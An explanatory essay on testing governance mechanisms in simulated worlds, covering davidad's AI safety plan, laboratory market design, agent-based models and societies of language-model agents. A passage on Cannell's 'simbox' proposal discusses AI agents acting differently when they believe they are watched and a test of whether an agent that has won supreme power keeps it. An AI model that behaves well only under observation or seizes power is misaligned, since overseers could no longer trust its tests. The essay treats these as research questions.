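# Testing New Governance Mechanisms in Simulated Worlds Before Using Them in the Real One

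## The proposal and the terms it uses

Researchers test new governance mechanisms in simulated worlds to learn how they work before a real society adopts them. A governance mechanism is a rule or set of rules that a group uses to make, enforce or change collective decisions, such as a voting rule, a tax schedule or a system of sanctions. The researcher builds a setting far simpler than any real society, puts people, computer programs or AI models in it under the mechanism, and records what they do. Then the researcher changes the rule and runs the world again. Economists have done this with paid volunteers for decades, and computer modellers have done it with programmed agents for about as long. Using groups of AI models is much newer.

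### A comment and a reply

The idea appears in a comment on *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a December 2022 post on the forum LessWrong by davidad (David Dalrymple), a software engineer who later directed a British government research programme on AI safety. The post sets out a plan for building very powerful AI without a catastrophe. The commenter found the plan "far too ambitious" and wrote that "We have never steered any world." They suggested starting instead with a system that simulates worlds unlike ours and much simpler, and that can answer questions about what would have happened in them under different choices. People could use such a system to look for ways of steering that work in general, and not just in one world. The first job would be to test new systems of governance such as futarchy, because nobody knows whether they work.

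The plan separates jobs that a single large neural network would do together: learning how the world works and what people want, planning on that basis, and acting. AI services would help scientists write a world-model, a formal description of how the world behaves, which in one reader's summary would range from quantum chemistry to strawberries on a plate. Because no single model is sure to be right, the world-model would contain a set of probability distributions, and a policy would have to perform acceptably under all of them. Other AI services would help human stakeholders express their preferences in the same formal language. A "bargaining solver" would then work out what each candidate policy is worth to each stakeholder and select one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Stakeholders would compare the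 selected policy with a forecast of the world without it and decide whether to go ahead by something like a weighted majority vote. In a comment elsewhere, davidad put the chance of all this working in time at about 30 per cent.

The whole plan depends on an accurate model of our own world. The commenter's proposal drops that requirement, but it has to model human behaviour. davidad wanted the world-model to stay largely agnostic about human behaviour, because anyone with a detailed model of how people respond to language could use it to find policies that manipulate them. A trial of a governance mechanism cannot leave that behaviour out. Whether a fine deters overfishing, for example, depends on what fishers do when they face one, so a simulation without their behaviour cannot test the fine.

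Another commenter asked for a minimal toy example showing that the mathematics of the plan works, but that request concerns a proof technique rather than institutions. davidad replied to the request for simpler worlds, which does concern institutions, by sketching how a trial might go. Forecasters would write very stylised models in the manner of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which builds tools for expressing estimates as probability distributions. Each model would map possible actions to outcomes. A broader group of stakeholders would supply the mappings from outcomes to utility, one for each stakeholder.

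In symbols, let *f*(*o* | *a*) be the probability that the forecasters give to outcome *o* if the group takes action *a*, and let *u*ᵢ(*o*) be the utility of that outcome to stakeholder *i*. The value of the action to that stakeholder is then

*U*ᵢ(*a*) = Σₒ *f*(*o* | *a*) · *u*ᵢ(*o*),

the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities.

In an invented example of this separation, two villages share a lake and must choose a yearly catch of 40 or 60 tonnes. The forecasters give the fish stock an 80 per cent chance of staying healthy at 40 tonnes and a 50 per cent chance at 60. Both villages value the catch at one point per tonne, but the east village gives a healthy stock 50 points and the west village gives it 100. For the east village, the smaller catch is worth 40 + 40 = 80 points and the larger one 60 + 25 = 85. For the west village, the figures are 120 and 110. The villages accept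 the same forecast but disagree about the catch, and both options are Pareto-optimal because each is better for one village. They need a further rule to choose, perhaps a lottery between the two catches (the bargaining solver in the original plan also allowed for randomisation). If the forecasters then lower the chance of a healthy stock at 60 tonnes to 30 per cent, the larger catch falls to 75 points for the east village and 90 for the west, and both villages prefer the smaller catch even though their values have not changed.

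In a simulated lake, the experimenter can run both catches several hundred times and count how often the fish stock survives. This also tests the forecast for the rejected catch, whereas villagers on a real lake would learn only the result of the catch they chose.

Futarchy, which the commenter named, is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people vote on goals while betting markets choose the policies expected to reach them. The scheme in the reply also separates goals from predictions, but it replaces the markets with written models and the common goal with separate utility functions.

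In March 2024 davidad added a note to the post saying that the draft was largely outdated and that the thesis of a new programme, Safeguarded AI, had overtaken it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme, which has £59 million in funding according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme has since changed course. In an interview with ARIA (2025), davidad explained that the dedicated machine-learning team the programme had been about to select now seemed much less valuable, because many of the abilities it was to develop would probably arrive soon anyway. Nora Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI had become less likely. The programme now builds tools for machine-checked proof and applies them first to cybersecurity. Some of the old plan survives in its interest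 in how stakeholders might deliberate over acceptable risks, and in bargaining solutions that combine their preferences even when information about those preferences is incomplete. Its technical areas do not include trials of governance mechanisms in toy worlds. The work closest to the commenter's suggestion comes from other fields, and much of it is older than the post.

### Terms

The lake is a common-pool resource, which everyone can draw on and which collapses if they draw too much. Suppose the villages elect a council, the council sets the catch each spring, and any boat that exceeds its share pays a fine. The election, the quota and the fine make up a governance mechanism. The villagers' temperament and the state of the fish are not part of it. This distinction matters when a trial goes badly, because the same mechanism may fail or succeed depending on whether the villagers distrust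 each other.

A *multipolar world* is one in which several independent actors hold power and none can dictate the outcome. The two villages form a very small one, as long as each has its own boats and could ignore the council. If the east village bought the lake and hired guards, the world would no longer be multipolar, and the only question left would be what the owner wants. The commenter's term describes a different situation from the post's, in which a founding coalition bargains first and then deploys one top-level policy, possibly for decades. In a multipolar world the bargaining is never settled for good, because any actor may later leave the arrangement.

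*Steering* means choosing rules or interventions so that a world of independent actors moves towards a chosen outcome. A tax on landed fish steers the villages towards a smaller catch. Ordering each boat to catch less, with guards to enforce the order, also reduces the catch, but it takes away the actors' independence. *Reflecting on steering pitfalls and history*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky's broader use of the word, which covers attempts to foresee future states of the world, from climate change to utopia, and to act accordingly. Karnofsky judged the historical record of such attempts to be not particularly great. The post argues that his judgement conflates two different things and takes far too narrow a view of history, though it agrees with him that communism is an unavoidable example.

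Central banks steer inflation, and the states that signed the Montreal Protocol steered industry away from chemicals that destroy ozone, so the claim that nobody has ever steered any world looks too strong if taken literally. But nobody has steered a whole world and then run it again without the steering.

The word also tends to obscure a difference between the experimenter's position and a government's. An experimenter stands outside the simulated world and can impose a tax on it at will, whereas a government that wants the same tax on a real sea is one of the actors and must persuade the others to accept it. A trial can therefore show that a mechanism works once it is in force, but it leaves open whether anyone could bring it into force unless the experimenter makes adoption part of the game and lets the inhabitants refuse.

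A *simulated world* is any simplified setting built for study, whether its inhabitants are programs, AI models or people playing under set rules. This is broader than the everyday sense of "simulation", which suggests a computer. For example, eight students can inhabit a simulated world of the lake by drawing tokens from a shared account that grows by half each round if they leave enough in it. The term is also broader than the "verified simulator" in davidad's plan, which is software meant to search for ways a proposed policy could go wrong.

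The *target* is the real institution or population the researcher wants to learn about. For the eight students, it might be the cod fleets of the North Atlantic, the farmers along one irrigation canal in Nepal, or groups of strangers in general. A finding that students keep to a quota when they can talk to each other first may carry over fairly well to a canal where thirty farmers meet every week, but rather badly to fleets from nine countries whose captains never speak to each other. External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another, and researchers can't assess it without naming a target.

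### Stand-ins for people, and AI agents as the subject

Some simulated worlds contain language-model agents. These are programs that use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to interpret their situation and choose their actions, usually with a memory of earlier events. The conclusions a trial with these agents can support depend on why the agents were included.

Suppose that a city council and a computing company each use fifty AI agents to test the same new voting rule for dividing a budget. The council wants to know how residents would vote, so it gives each agent the profile of a resident. Its agents are *stand-ins*, simulated agents used in place of human beings. The company already runs AI agents that compete for a limited supply of computing time, and it wants to know whether the rule would stop them from hoarding it. Its agents are not stand-ins, because the rule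 will govern the agents themselves.

The two trials could use the same software and produce the same results, but applying the council's result to the city depends on more assumptions. The agents must respond to the rule as residents would, the simulated budget must resemble the city's in whatever respects drive the outcome, and fifty agents in one afternoon must be informative about a hundred thousand people over several years. If the agents don't respond as residents would, the result is unreliable even if the other assumptions hold. This problem is hard to notice because an agent can write a convincing speech for a pensioner and then vote as no pensioner would.

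The company's inference is shorter because it can leave that step out. Its test subjects may be the same model, under the same instructions, as the agents it means to govern, so it does not need a theory of human behaviour. The company must still ask whether a small trial predicts a large system and whether the agents behave the same way when real computing time is at stake. The model may also be replaced within months by one that behaves differently, whereas most of the council's residents will be the same people next year.

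A commenter on davidad's post had already described a related plan, "LOVE in a simbox", in which developers would train and evaluate new AI designs inside large simulations that draw more on video games than on physics. The commenter thought the simplest useful version might run on a language model alone. Ammann's plans include a more everyday case, in which many AI agents would work in parallel on a shared store of models and proofs, each on its own copy, and the store could reject any contribution that lacked a valid proof. This rule would govern who may change a shared record. Because it applies to AI agents, an engineer could test it beforehand on the same agents, without needing stand-ins.

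Some cases are mixed. An AI agent that haggles for a shopper is itself subject to the market's rules, but it pursues the shopper's wishes, so a trial that invents those wishes brings back part of the council's problem. Trials with laboratory participants have a milder version of this problem. A student paid a few pounds for an hour of pretend fishing has human motives, but they may not be the same as those of someone with a boat to pay off.

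### Kinds of simulated world

Simulated worlds differ in who lives in them, which largely determines how much experimenters can control and how often they can restart the world. The oldest computer-based kind is the agent-based model, in which many agents follow behavioural rules and their interactions produce the overall pattern. The table's entries on reruns are rough orders of magnitude.

| Kind of world | Who inhabits it | What the experimenter controls | How often it can be rerun |
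|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model | Programs with written or learned rules of behaviour | Everything, including how the agents decide | Thousands of times or more; exact repeats are possible |
| Laboratory economy | Paid volunteers, often students | The rules, payments and information, but not the people's motives | Dozens of sessions, each with new participants to recruit and pay |
| Group of language-model agents | AI models, as stand-ins or as the subject | The rules, instructions, memory and choice of model, but only indirectly the behaviour | Dozens to thousands of times, at a cost per run; a change of model can prevent an exact repeat |
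| Long-running game world or AI society | Players who come and go, or AI agents over long periods | The starting conditions and some rules; less and less as a history builds up | Seldom, and often only once |
| Role-playing exercise | People in assigned roles, such as ministers or company heads | The scenario, the roles and the umpire's rulings | A handful of times, rarely with the same people |

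## The argument for starting with simpler worlds

The case for trying a governance mechanism in a simulated world first rests on five premises:

1. Theory alone cannot predict how a new mechanism will behave among people who pursue their own interests.
2. A trial on a real society is slow, costly and hard to undo, and it has no control group.
3. An experimenter can rerun a simulated world with one rule changed, and so find out what would have happened otherwise.
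4. Some of what the experimenter learns carries over to the target.
5. Researchers can do the work in time for it to matter.

Most of the disagreement is about whether results from a simulated world apply to the real one, because an experimenter can do everything else properly and still learn only about the simulation.

### Theory leaves gaps

Economists who design markets have found that theory doesn't always cover the market they are designing. Every year more than 20,000 new American doctors rank the hospitals where they want to train, the hospitals rank the doctors, and an algorithm matches them. Theorists had proved that if each applicant wants a single job, there is always a stable matching, meaning one where no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. But about a thousand applicants belong to couples who want two jobs in the same city, and with couples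 a stable matching may not exist. Alvin Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, recalls that when he redesigned the system in the mid-1990s, the standard theorems' conclusions did not apply to it. He had no proof that his algorithm would work, so he ran it on the rankings from earlier years, and it found a stable matching every time.

Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, is a less happy case. In 2003 Congress told the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, to set the prices of medical supplies by auction. CMS chose two unusual rules. It set the price at the median of the winning bids, and it let winners withdraw after seeing the price. Nobody had a full theory of how the rules would interact. Critics suspected they would encourage absurdly low bids, and Merlob, Plott and Zhang tested this on students in *The CMS Auction*.

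In the laboratory, 12 or 16 sellers each had one unit to sell, at a cost between 100 and 1,000 points, and the buyer wanted seven units. A seller with a cost of 900 risks nothing by bidding the minimum of 50, because the bid wins a place and the seller can withdraw if the price turns out too low. But the bid also lowers the median, and when several sellers do this, the price falls below the costs of other winners, who then withdraw. The buyer got all seven units in only 3 of 138 rounds, and got none in about one round in five.

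Theory predicted behaviour much better in the standard auction that the experimenters ran for comparison, in which the lowest losing bid sets the price and winners must deliver. In theory, sellers in such an auction should bid their true cost. Most of the students roughly did, and the price came within 5 per cent of the competitive level in 36 of 52 rounds. Theory can therefore predict behaviour, but it does so best for mechanisms that economists have studied for decades, and few new mechanisms have had that much study.

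Even a well-studied design can produce surprises. Plott (1997), in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*, describes how laboratory work informed the rules, software and day-to-day management of the US government's first big sales of radio licences. Bidders in the early sales still used tactics the regulator had not expected, such as raising a bid far above the required minimum or bidding on a licence to punish a rival. *FCC Auction Design*, a blog post about an article by the experimental economists Porter and Smith, quotes their remark that these behaviours had appeared many times in laboratories. An economist interviewed in Agoric's *Computational Microeconomics Part 2* says that a designer can choose the rules of the game but not how people will interact under them.

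### A real society has one history

The first round of Medicare bidding began in July 2008, five years after Congress asked for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Durable Medical Equipment*, concerns about implementation halted that round and suppliers had to bid again. The median rule lasted until the 2021 round, which used new rules that CMS had issued in November 2018. Merlob and colleagues needed four 90-minute sessions within three weeks in 2010.

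The real trial was also hard to interpret. Merlob and colleagues cite a suggestion, made in a panel discussion, that CMS could adjust the quantities it credited to each supplier and so determine the price. If so, the pilot tested prices set by officials and provided little evidence about the auction.

A bad design can do serious damage before anyone corrects it. California deregulated wholesale electricity prices but kept regulating consumer prices. Roth notes that when wholesale prices rose far above the regulated ones, the utilities came close to bankruptcy.

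Even so, managers, councils and professions have steered real firms, towns and labour markets, and learned from doing it. In American medicine, for example, hospitals were hiring students two years before graduation by the 1940s. In 1945 the medical schools agreed to withhold transcripts and references until a set date, which stopped the early hiring but led to a last-minute scramble over offers. After several more years of adjustments, and without any simulation, the profession set up a central clearing house that filled over 95 per cent of the positions from 1951 into the 1970s.

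Nobody can tell from such a history how American hospitals would have fared after 1951 with a different algorithm. Britain came closer to an experiment, because its regions adopted different algorithms. Both regional algorithms that produced stable matchings survived, while most of the others failed. But Newcastle and Edinburgh differ in many ways, so the algorithm might not be why Newcastle's scheme failed and Edinburgh's lasted.

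### Changing one rule at a time

Roth and the economist John Kagel tested the two cities' algorithms in the laboratory to settle this. Six volunteers played employers and six played workers. They could agree on a match early, at a cost of one or two dollars each, or wait for the final period. After ten markets without a clearing house, half of the sessions used Edinburgh's algorithm for the final period and half used Newcastle's. At first this made no difference, but by the last five of the 25 markets, early matching had declined under Edinburgh's algorithm and not under Newcastle's. The volunteers, payments and timetable were the same in both conditions, so the algorithm explains the difference. This makes it more likely that the algorithms explain the British record too.

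The Medicare experiments show that this method can also test a mechanism's rules separately. When the students played the standard auction with a right to withdraw, the price fell to 84 per cent of the competitive level and the buyer got 5.8 of the seven units on average. With the median price but no right to withdraw, the buyer got all seven, though some sellers had to deliver at a loss. With both rules and more experienced sellers, the price fell to 35 per cent of the competitive level. Removing only one of the two rules would have left an auction that was still worse than the standard one.

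Computer worlds allow closer comparisons because the experimenter can repeat chance events as well as rules. A seed is the number that starts a program's random draws, and two runs with the same seed can face the same storms or harvests. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents govern a common-pool resource, includes a list of matched seeds for such comparisons. Designers must also keep their own expectations out of the world. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) compares three stylised systems of government in a setting run by an AI "game master". The game master's instructions do not mention preferred outcomes, and it never introduces corrupt events of its own.

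Realism can undo this control. *Emergence World* (2026) connects its AI agents to New York's weather, the news and the internet, so they respond to events the operator did not write. Its designers accept that they cannot cleanly trace long-run behaviour to any single feedback loop inside the world.

Reruns also test only the changes someone thinks to make. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a real finding with a wrong explanation. The planned variations did not include the one that could show the explanation was wrong while the finding held, and the researchers thought of it only after auditing the transcripts. An experimenter may therefore know that a rule made a difference but be wrong about why, and the reason matters a good deal when the rule has to work somewhere else.

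### What carries over

Any simplification may remove the feature that decides the outcome. Roth and Elliott Peranson, for example, used artificial markets to see how many people are affected by whether a matching algorithm favours employers or applicants. In a market of 500 employers and 500 applicants, where tastes were unrelated and everyone ranked every option, the choice could change the job of over 90 per cent of applicants. When each applicant ranked only a small, fixed number of employers, the share shrank towards zero as the market grew. Doctors rank only hospitals that have interviewed them, usually fewer than 15, and in the real match the choice affected about 20 people out of more than 20,000.

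A model without interviews would therefore have predicted a bitter conflict between doctors and hospitals over something that hardly mattered. The remedy was to add the missing detail and run the model again, which is probably the best general answer to the objection. But this works only when somebody suspects what is missing. Raymond Douglas, who researches how people might gradually lose influence to AI, complains in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 list of research projects, that many models assume property rights will hold. If AI might weaken those rights, such models cannot show what would happen then.

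Numbers from a simulated world rarely transfer to the real one. Students sold imaginary units at 35 per cent of the competitive price, but that is no reason to expect real wheelchairs to sell at that percentage. The explanation for the result is more likely to transfer, because a free right to withdraw gives a company the same reason to bid low as it gives a student. Merlob and colleagues argue that doubters must explain why principles that operated so clearly in the laboratory would stop operating in the field. This argument is fair when the experimenters understand why the mechanism failed, but much less persuasive when they have only an average and no account of what produced it.

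Medicare's later changes fit their diagnosis. CMS's *Bid Results for Round 2021 of the DMEPOS Competitive Bidding Program* confirms that the agency replaced the median with the highest winning bid, and CMS's *Durable Medical Equipment Prosthetics Orthotics Supplies Competitive Bidding Program Updates* reports a further change to the 75th percentile of winning bids. For the 2028 round, CMS has proposed doubling the bond that bidders post in some competitions to deter "disingenuous bids". But the agency credited stakeholder feedback for the switch away from the median, so these changes support the laboratory result only modestly.

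### Why a failure tells more than a success

A simulated world is usually a less demanding test of a mechanism than the real one, because it has fewer people, fewer products, less money at stake and less time in which to find loopholes. A mechanism that fails in simulation will therefore probably not do better in the real world, though one that succeeds may still fail there because of difficulties the simulation left out. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar point about software when he observed that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

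The rule reverses when the simulated world is harder in a way that matters. A mechanism that relies on reputation will fail if it is tested on AI agents that forget who broke a promise two rounds ago, but the failure is better evidence of the agents' poor memory than of a flaw in the mechanism. Agents can also be better than people at manipulating a mechanism. Roth cites simulations by Ünver which suggest that programmed agents with a wide choice of strategies might learn to manipulate unstable matching algorithms more thoroughly than human volunteers did. A mechanism that fails under that much manipulation could still work for people who manipulate it less.

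Experimenters can check whether the participants are the cause of a failure by running a familiar mechanism in the same world. The students whose Medicare auction failed did well in the standard one, so they were able to take part in an auction. Inexperience doesn't explain the failure either, since the share of minimum bids rose from 12 to 26 per cent as the students gained practice.

An example with invented numbers shows how much a single test should change someone's mind. Suppose that a new mechanism has a 0.2 chance of working in the target. A mechanism that would work there passes the simulated test 80 per cent of the time, and one that would not work passes 40 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it works, given a pass, is

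(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 / 0.48 ≈ 0.33,

and given a fail it is

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.04 / 0.52 ≈ 0.08.

Passing the test doubles the odds that the mechanism will work, and failing it cuts them to a third. Even after a pass, the mechanism has only a one in three chance of working.

Rerunning a simulation reduces the effect of luck, but it cannot correct for what the simulation leaves out. If a mechanism succeeds in about half of its runs, ten runs measure that rate with a margin of error of around 31 percentage points, and a thousand runs reduce the margin to about 3. Some mechanisms, however, keep succeeding only because the simulated world lacks whatever would make them fail in reality. Suppose this happens with 30 per cent of the mechanisms that would fail in the target, while 95 per cent of those that would work there also do well on average in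 the simulation. A thousand good runs then raise the probability that a mechanism would work in the target to 44 per cent, and a million more would not change it. Someone who counted each pass as fresh evidence would reach 99 per cent after ten.

The table adds a harder world for comparison, again with invented numbers. There a pass is informative and a fail means little.

| Test | Passes if it would work in the target | Passes if it would not | Probability it works after a pass | After a fail |
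|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, easier world | 80% | 40% | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| A thousand runs, same world | 95% | 30% | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| One run, harder world | 30% | 10% | 0.43 | 0.16 |

A second simulated world with different simplifications provides more evidence than further reruns of the first. If it has the same pass rates as the thousand-run test and its errors are unrelated, good results in both raise the probability to 0.71. Roth also faced the limits of reruns when he studied the medical match. His reruns on past rankings suggested that only about one applicant in a thousand could gain by misreporting preferences, but this result depended on the past rankings being honest. If doctors had learned to game the old system, every rerun would have contained the same distortion. Roth and Peranson avoided this problem in their artificial markets, where they generated the preferences themselves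 and so knew what they were.

An inexpensive test can also make people too confident. Turkle, in *Simulation and its Discontents*, describes professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who thought simulation central to the future of their fields but feared that even sceptical scientists would be taken in by its beautiful pictures. A council that has watched a simulated town flourish under a new voting rule may skip the small trial it would otherwise have run. Without a test, though, the council would have only its own reasoning to go on. Luu, in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, objects on similar grounds to programmers who use Dijkstra's remark to rank informal reasoning above testing. A sensible precaution is to write down beforehand what would count as a failure, and to treat a pass only as a reason to run a harder test. Small real-world trials can mislead too, since some pilots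 have failed when governments expanded them.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. It says simulation is useful for exposing unintended consequences rather than for prediction, which requires little more than a simpler world can provide.

### Other proposals to simulate societies

Douglas's list includes a project that he calls "Simulating entire civilizations". He points out that researchers can now run experiments in which hundreds of AI agents interact. He wants to know how ideas spread through such groups, which ideas survive, how cooperation works, and whether a group of AIs can get out of a bad situation that is fairly stable because no member gains by changing course alone. His reasons are that the work may shed light on human groups and that groups of AIs will matter in their own right. He thinks that in the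 long run this research might give an empirical understanding of how civilizations develop, which he considers close to a precondition for a good future with very advanced AI.

The list also includes new mechanisms for collective decisions, as something better AI might make possible. Douglas does not propose testing them in the simulated civilizations, but the two projects would fit together well, because a simulated group stuck in a bad equilibrium is a natural place to test a rule meant to get it out.

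Jacob Cannell, the commenter behind the "simbox" plan, has a different purpose. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he wants to learn which designs for AI agents produce altruists. His agents would grow up, cooperate and compete in closed worlds that range from text adventures to lifelike fantasy settings with magic in place of technology. Panels of human judges would score how the agents treat one another. In the final test, the agent that has won supreme power must choose between keeping it at everyone else's expense and sacrificing itself to revive and empower the others. Cannell argues that engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation, and that testing powerful AI in the only real world we have would be far more reckless. The comparison makes his method seem somewhat more reliable than it is, because nuclear simulations rest on well-established physics and there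 is no equally reliable theory of societies.

Cannell would vary the agents to see which behave well, whereas a test of governance would keep the agents fixed and vary the rules. Both depend on the agents not changing their behavior because they think they are being watched, a problem Cannell discusses at length. An agent that believes its life is a test with a reward at the end has a selfish reason to be kind, so he would raise his agents without any knowledge of computers and preferably without religions that promise divine judgement. Today's language models are trained on text about both, so his precaution is hard to apply to them.

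*Blog post review* (2022), which is sympathetic but doubtful about the plan, asks how large such a world must be. A small village might expose a psychopath, but a larger world would be needed to show how an agent treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also hide ambition that would appear in a richer one. The reviewer expects simboxes to give some evidence on whether a society of diverse AIs would keep power roughly equal or let a few take over, which is as much a question about multipolar worlds as about the agents. In *CERN for AI*, Ljubiša Bojić proposes a larger-scale research centre for testing AI in simulations.

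### Is there enough time?

On the whole, the reviewer expected Cannell's plan to fail, either because computing costs would make it uncompetitive or because developers would release their systems without adequate testing. A similar worry applies to governance research. If AI changes the economy within a few years, a programme that moves gradually from simple models of lakes to simple models of cities may produce findings that no longer apply to the real world.

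Market designers have worked to tight deadlines before. Roth reports that the medical match, the radio licences and the electricity markets each took only about a year from commission to finished design. For the medical match, experiments and computation fitted into that year, and they were useful because there was no time to wait for new theorems. AI progress also speeds up the research. Groups of language-model agents could let researchers run experiments without recruiting volunteers, and Douglas would like tools that make such experiments as easy to set up as asking an AI to write a small program. If the agents stand in for people, this saves less time than it seems to, because someone must check that they behave like people, and their behaviour can change with the wording of their instructions.

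Adoption usually takes longer than testing. The Medicare auction failed in the laboratory in 2010, before its planned expansion to half of the country in 2013, but CMS did not publish the rule that replaced the median price until eight years after the experiment. A faster simulation would not have shortened that delay. The time objection is therefore strongest for mechanisms that need a legislature to act, and weakest for rules that govern AI agents, because the company running the agents could change those rules the day after a test.

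## Computer models with programmed or trained agents

Markets and organisations are among the main things people simulate with agent-based models (Bonabeau, *Agent-based modeling*, 2002). To test an institution in such a model, the programmer writes it as a separate part of the program, so that they can replace it with another without changing the agents or their environment.

### The parts of a model

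An invented model of the lake might start with the fish. If the lake holds *S* tonnes of them at the start of a year and the boats catch *C* tonnes, next year's stock could be

*S* + 0.5 · *S* · (1 − *S*/1000) − *C*.

The fish stock grows fastest at 500 tonnes, when it adds 125 tonnes a year. The agents are twenty boats, each with its own debts, record of past catches and behavioural rule, such as "fish a little more than last year if the neighbours did". The institution is the part of the program that takes the boats' intended catches and works out what each may land and must pay. It could be a quota, a tax per tonne or a yearly vote. The programmer runs each version several hundred times with different random weather and compares the results on a chosen measure. The spread of the results matters as well as the average, since a rule that does well in nine runs may leave the lake without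 fish in the tenth.

Even without bad weather or disobedient boats, this model can mislead a programmer who simulates too few years. Suppose the lake starts with 1,000 tonnes of fish. Under a quota of 6 tonnes per boat, the stock settles at 600 tonnes. Under a quota of 6.5 tonnes, the boats take 130 tonnes a year, slightly more than the fish can ever replace. After ten years the stocks are still similar, at about 650 tonnes under the smaller quota and 600 under the larger, but under the larger quota the lake is empty in year 55. A programmer comparing total catches would therefore recommend the larger quota after simulating fifty years, but the smaller one after simulating a century.

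### Towns whose residents can leave

In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout suggested that people can choose their public services by moving to a town that offers what they want. *Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 1997) uses a model to compare ways for such towns to make decisions.

In a later book, Miller and Page (2007) explain the idea with a version small enough to work through by hand. Two towns have three residents each, and each town votes on whether to serve red or green chile at its annual picnic. In both towns two residents prefer green and one prefers red, so both serve green. The red-lovers have no reason to move, because the other town's picnic is no better. If one resident then moves for some unrelated reason, one town is left with equal numbers of red-lovers and green-lovers, and sooner or later a tied vote there goes to red. This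 random disturbance frees the towns from an outcome that no single resident could improve, because everyone can now move to the town that serves their favourite, and the result is stable.

In the full model, each town takes a yes-or-no position on eleven issues, which allows 2,048 platforms. Every resident has a randomly drawn weight for each issue, and a resident's happiness in a town is the sum of their weights for that town's positions. In each round, the towns set their platforms, and then the residents move to whichever town they like best. After a fixed number of rounds, the modellers measured the residents' total happiness.

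The modellers compared referenda on each issue with several forms of party competition. With a single town, referenda did best, followed by two parties competing for outright victory. Proportional representation, in which the town's platform blends the parties' platforms according to their votes, came third, and outright competition among more than two parties did worst. With more towns, this order reversed completely, and referenda did worst.

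The explanation is that referenda settle too quickly. Each town adopts the majority position on every issue, and within a few rounds nobody wants to move, even though people with different tastes still live together. Party competition keeps changing the platform of a divided town, which drives some residents out and sets off moves elsewhere. As a town's residents become more alike, its parties converge on what they want and the moving stops. Miller and Page compare this to annealing, in which a smith heats metal to loosen its structure and then cools it slowly so the atoms line up better.

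Someone who tested referenda in one simulated town and recommended them to a region of fifty towns would therefore have picked the worst option on the list. *A Replication and Analysis of Tiebout Competition Using an Agent-Based Computational Model* (Seagren, 2015) rebuilt the model and reproduced its results. The findings for one town held up well when Seagren varied the voters' preferences, but those for several towns were more sensitive, so it is less clear how far to trust the reversal between one town and many.

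The model also assumes that people's preferences do not depend on their neighbours. Penn (2004), in *Institutions and Sorting in a Model of Metropolitan Fragmentation*, dropped this assumption. Her hundred residents differ in income and share the cost of a public service through taxes. If *s* sets how progressive the tax is, a household with income *y* pays the share

*y*ˢ / (sum of *y*ˢ over all households in the town).

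With *s* = 2, a household with an income of 0.2 pays about 6 per cent of the cost if its only neighbour earns 0.8, but half if its neighbour earns 0.2. Poor residents therefore gain from having rich ones nearby, and lose when a rich district leaves. Penn let residents vote on whether to split their city, and secession almost always lowered total welfare. More choice of towns helped in one model and hurt in the other, mainly because the models make different assumptions about what people want from their neighbours.

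### Smaller price steps on Nasdaq

Whereas the model towns do not represent any particular place, Vincent Darley and Alexander Outkin modelled the Nasdaq stock exchange shortly before its rules changed. American share prices moved in steps of a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents, until 2001, when Nasdaq switched to steps of one cent. The consulting firm BiosGroup began building a simulation in about 1998 to find out what the switch would do. *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin, 2012) describes the simulation's design and forecasts.

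Agents in the simulated market trade a single share whose underlying value changes at random. Investors receive an imprecise signal of that value. Some trade on the difference between the signal and the price, while others follow price trends. Market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell, earn the spread between their buying and selling prices. Some agents have fixed strategies and others learn theirs. Nasdaq supplied records showing which dealer had made each trade, so the team could fit the simulated dealers to real ones. For some fairly simple strategies, the fit reached 60 to 70 per cent.

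The most useful result was that smaller price steps, combined with many traders using what the team called parasitic strategies, pushed prices in the simulation further from the share's underlying value. These traders get ahead of a dealer's offer by bidding slightly more. If a dealer offers to buy at $20, the old rule would have required them to bid at least $20.0625, but with one-cent steps $20.01 is enough. The dealer then loses business to traders who supply little liquidity themselves.

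The team made six predictions, and two outside sources help to check them. PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* (2001) summarises NASDAQ's report to its regulator. *Decimal Pricing Has Contributed to Lower Trading Costs* (2005) is an assessment by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Prices reflect underlying value less well | Strong but indirect evidence in favour, according to Outkin |
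| Trading volume rises by 15 to 600 per cent | Up 1 per cent by June 2001, according to PLANSPONSOR |
| No clear effect on investors' wealth | Spreads halved on small orders but fell only 3.8 per cent on the largest (PLANSPONSOR); large investors' trading costs were down 30 to 53 per cent by 2005 (GAO) |
| Dealers' strategies change abruptly | Clear support, according to Outkin |
| Spreads cluster at certain values | Nasdaq's economists found clustering in quotes |
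| Parasitic strategies work better | More traders stepped ahead of customers' orders, which Outkin takes as a sign of this |

Outkin (2019), in *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*, counts five of the six forecasts as correct but does not say which one failed, though it was probably the one for volume. Five out of six is a good record for forecasts made before the event, but it is somewhat weaker than it looks. One of the model's builders scored the forecasts, and it is hard to think of a result that would have contradicted an "ambiguous" effect on wealth. The list also leaves out the main benefit to investors, a fall in the average spread from 7.8 to 3.8 cents.

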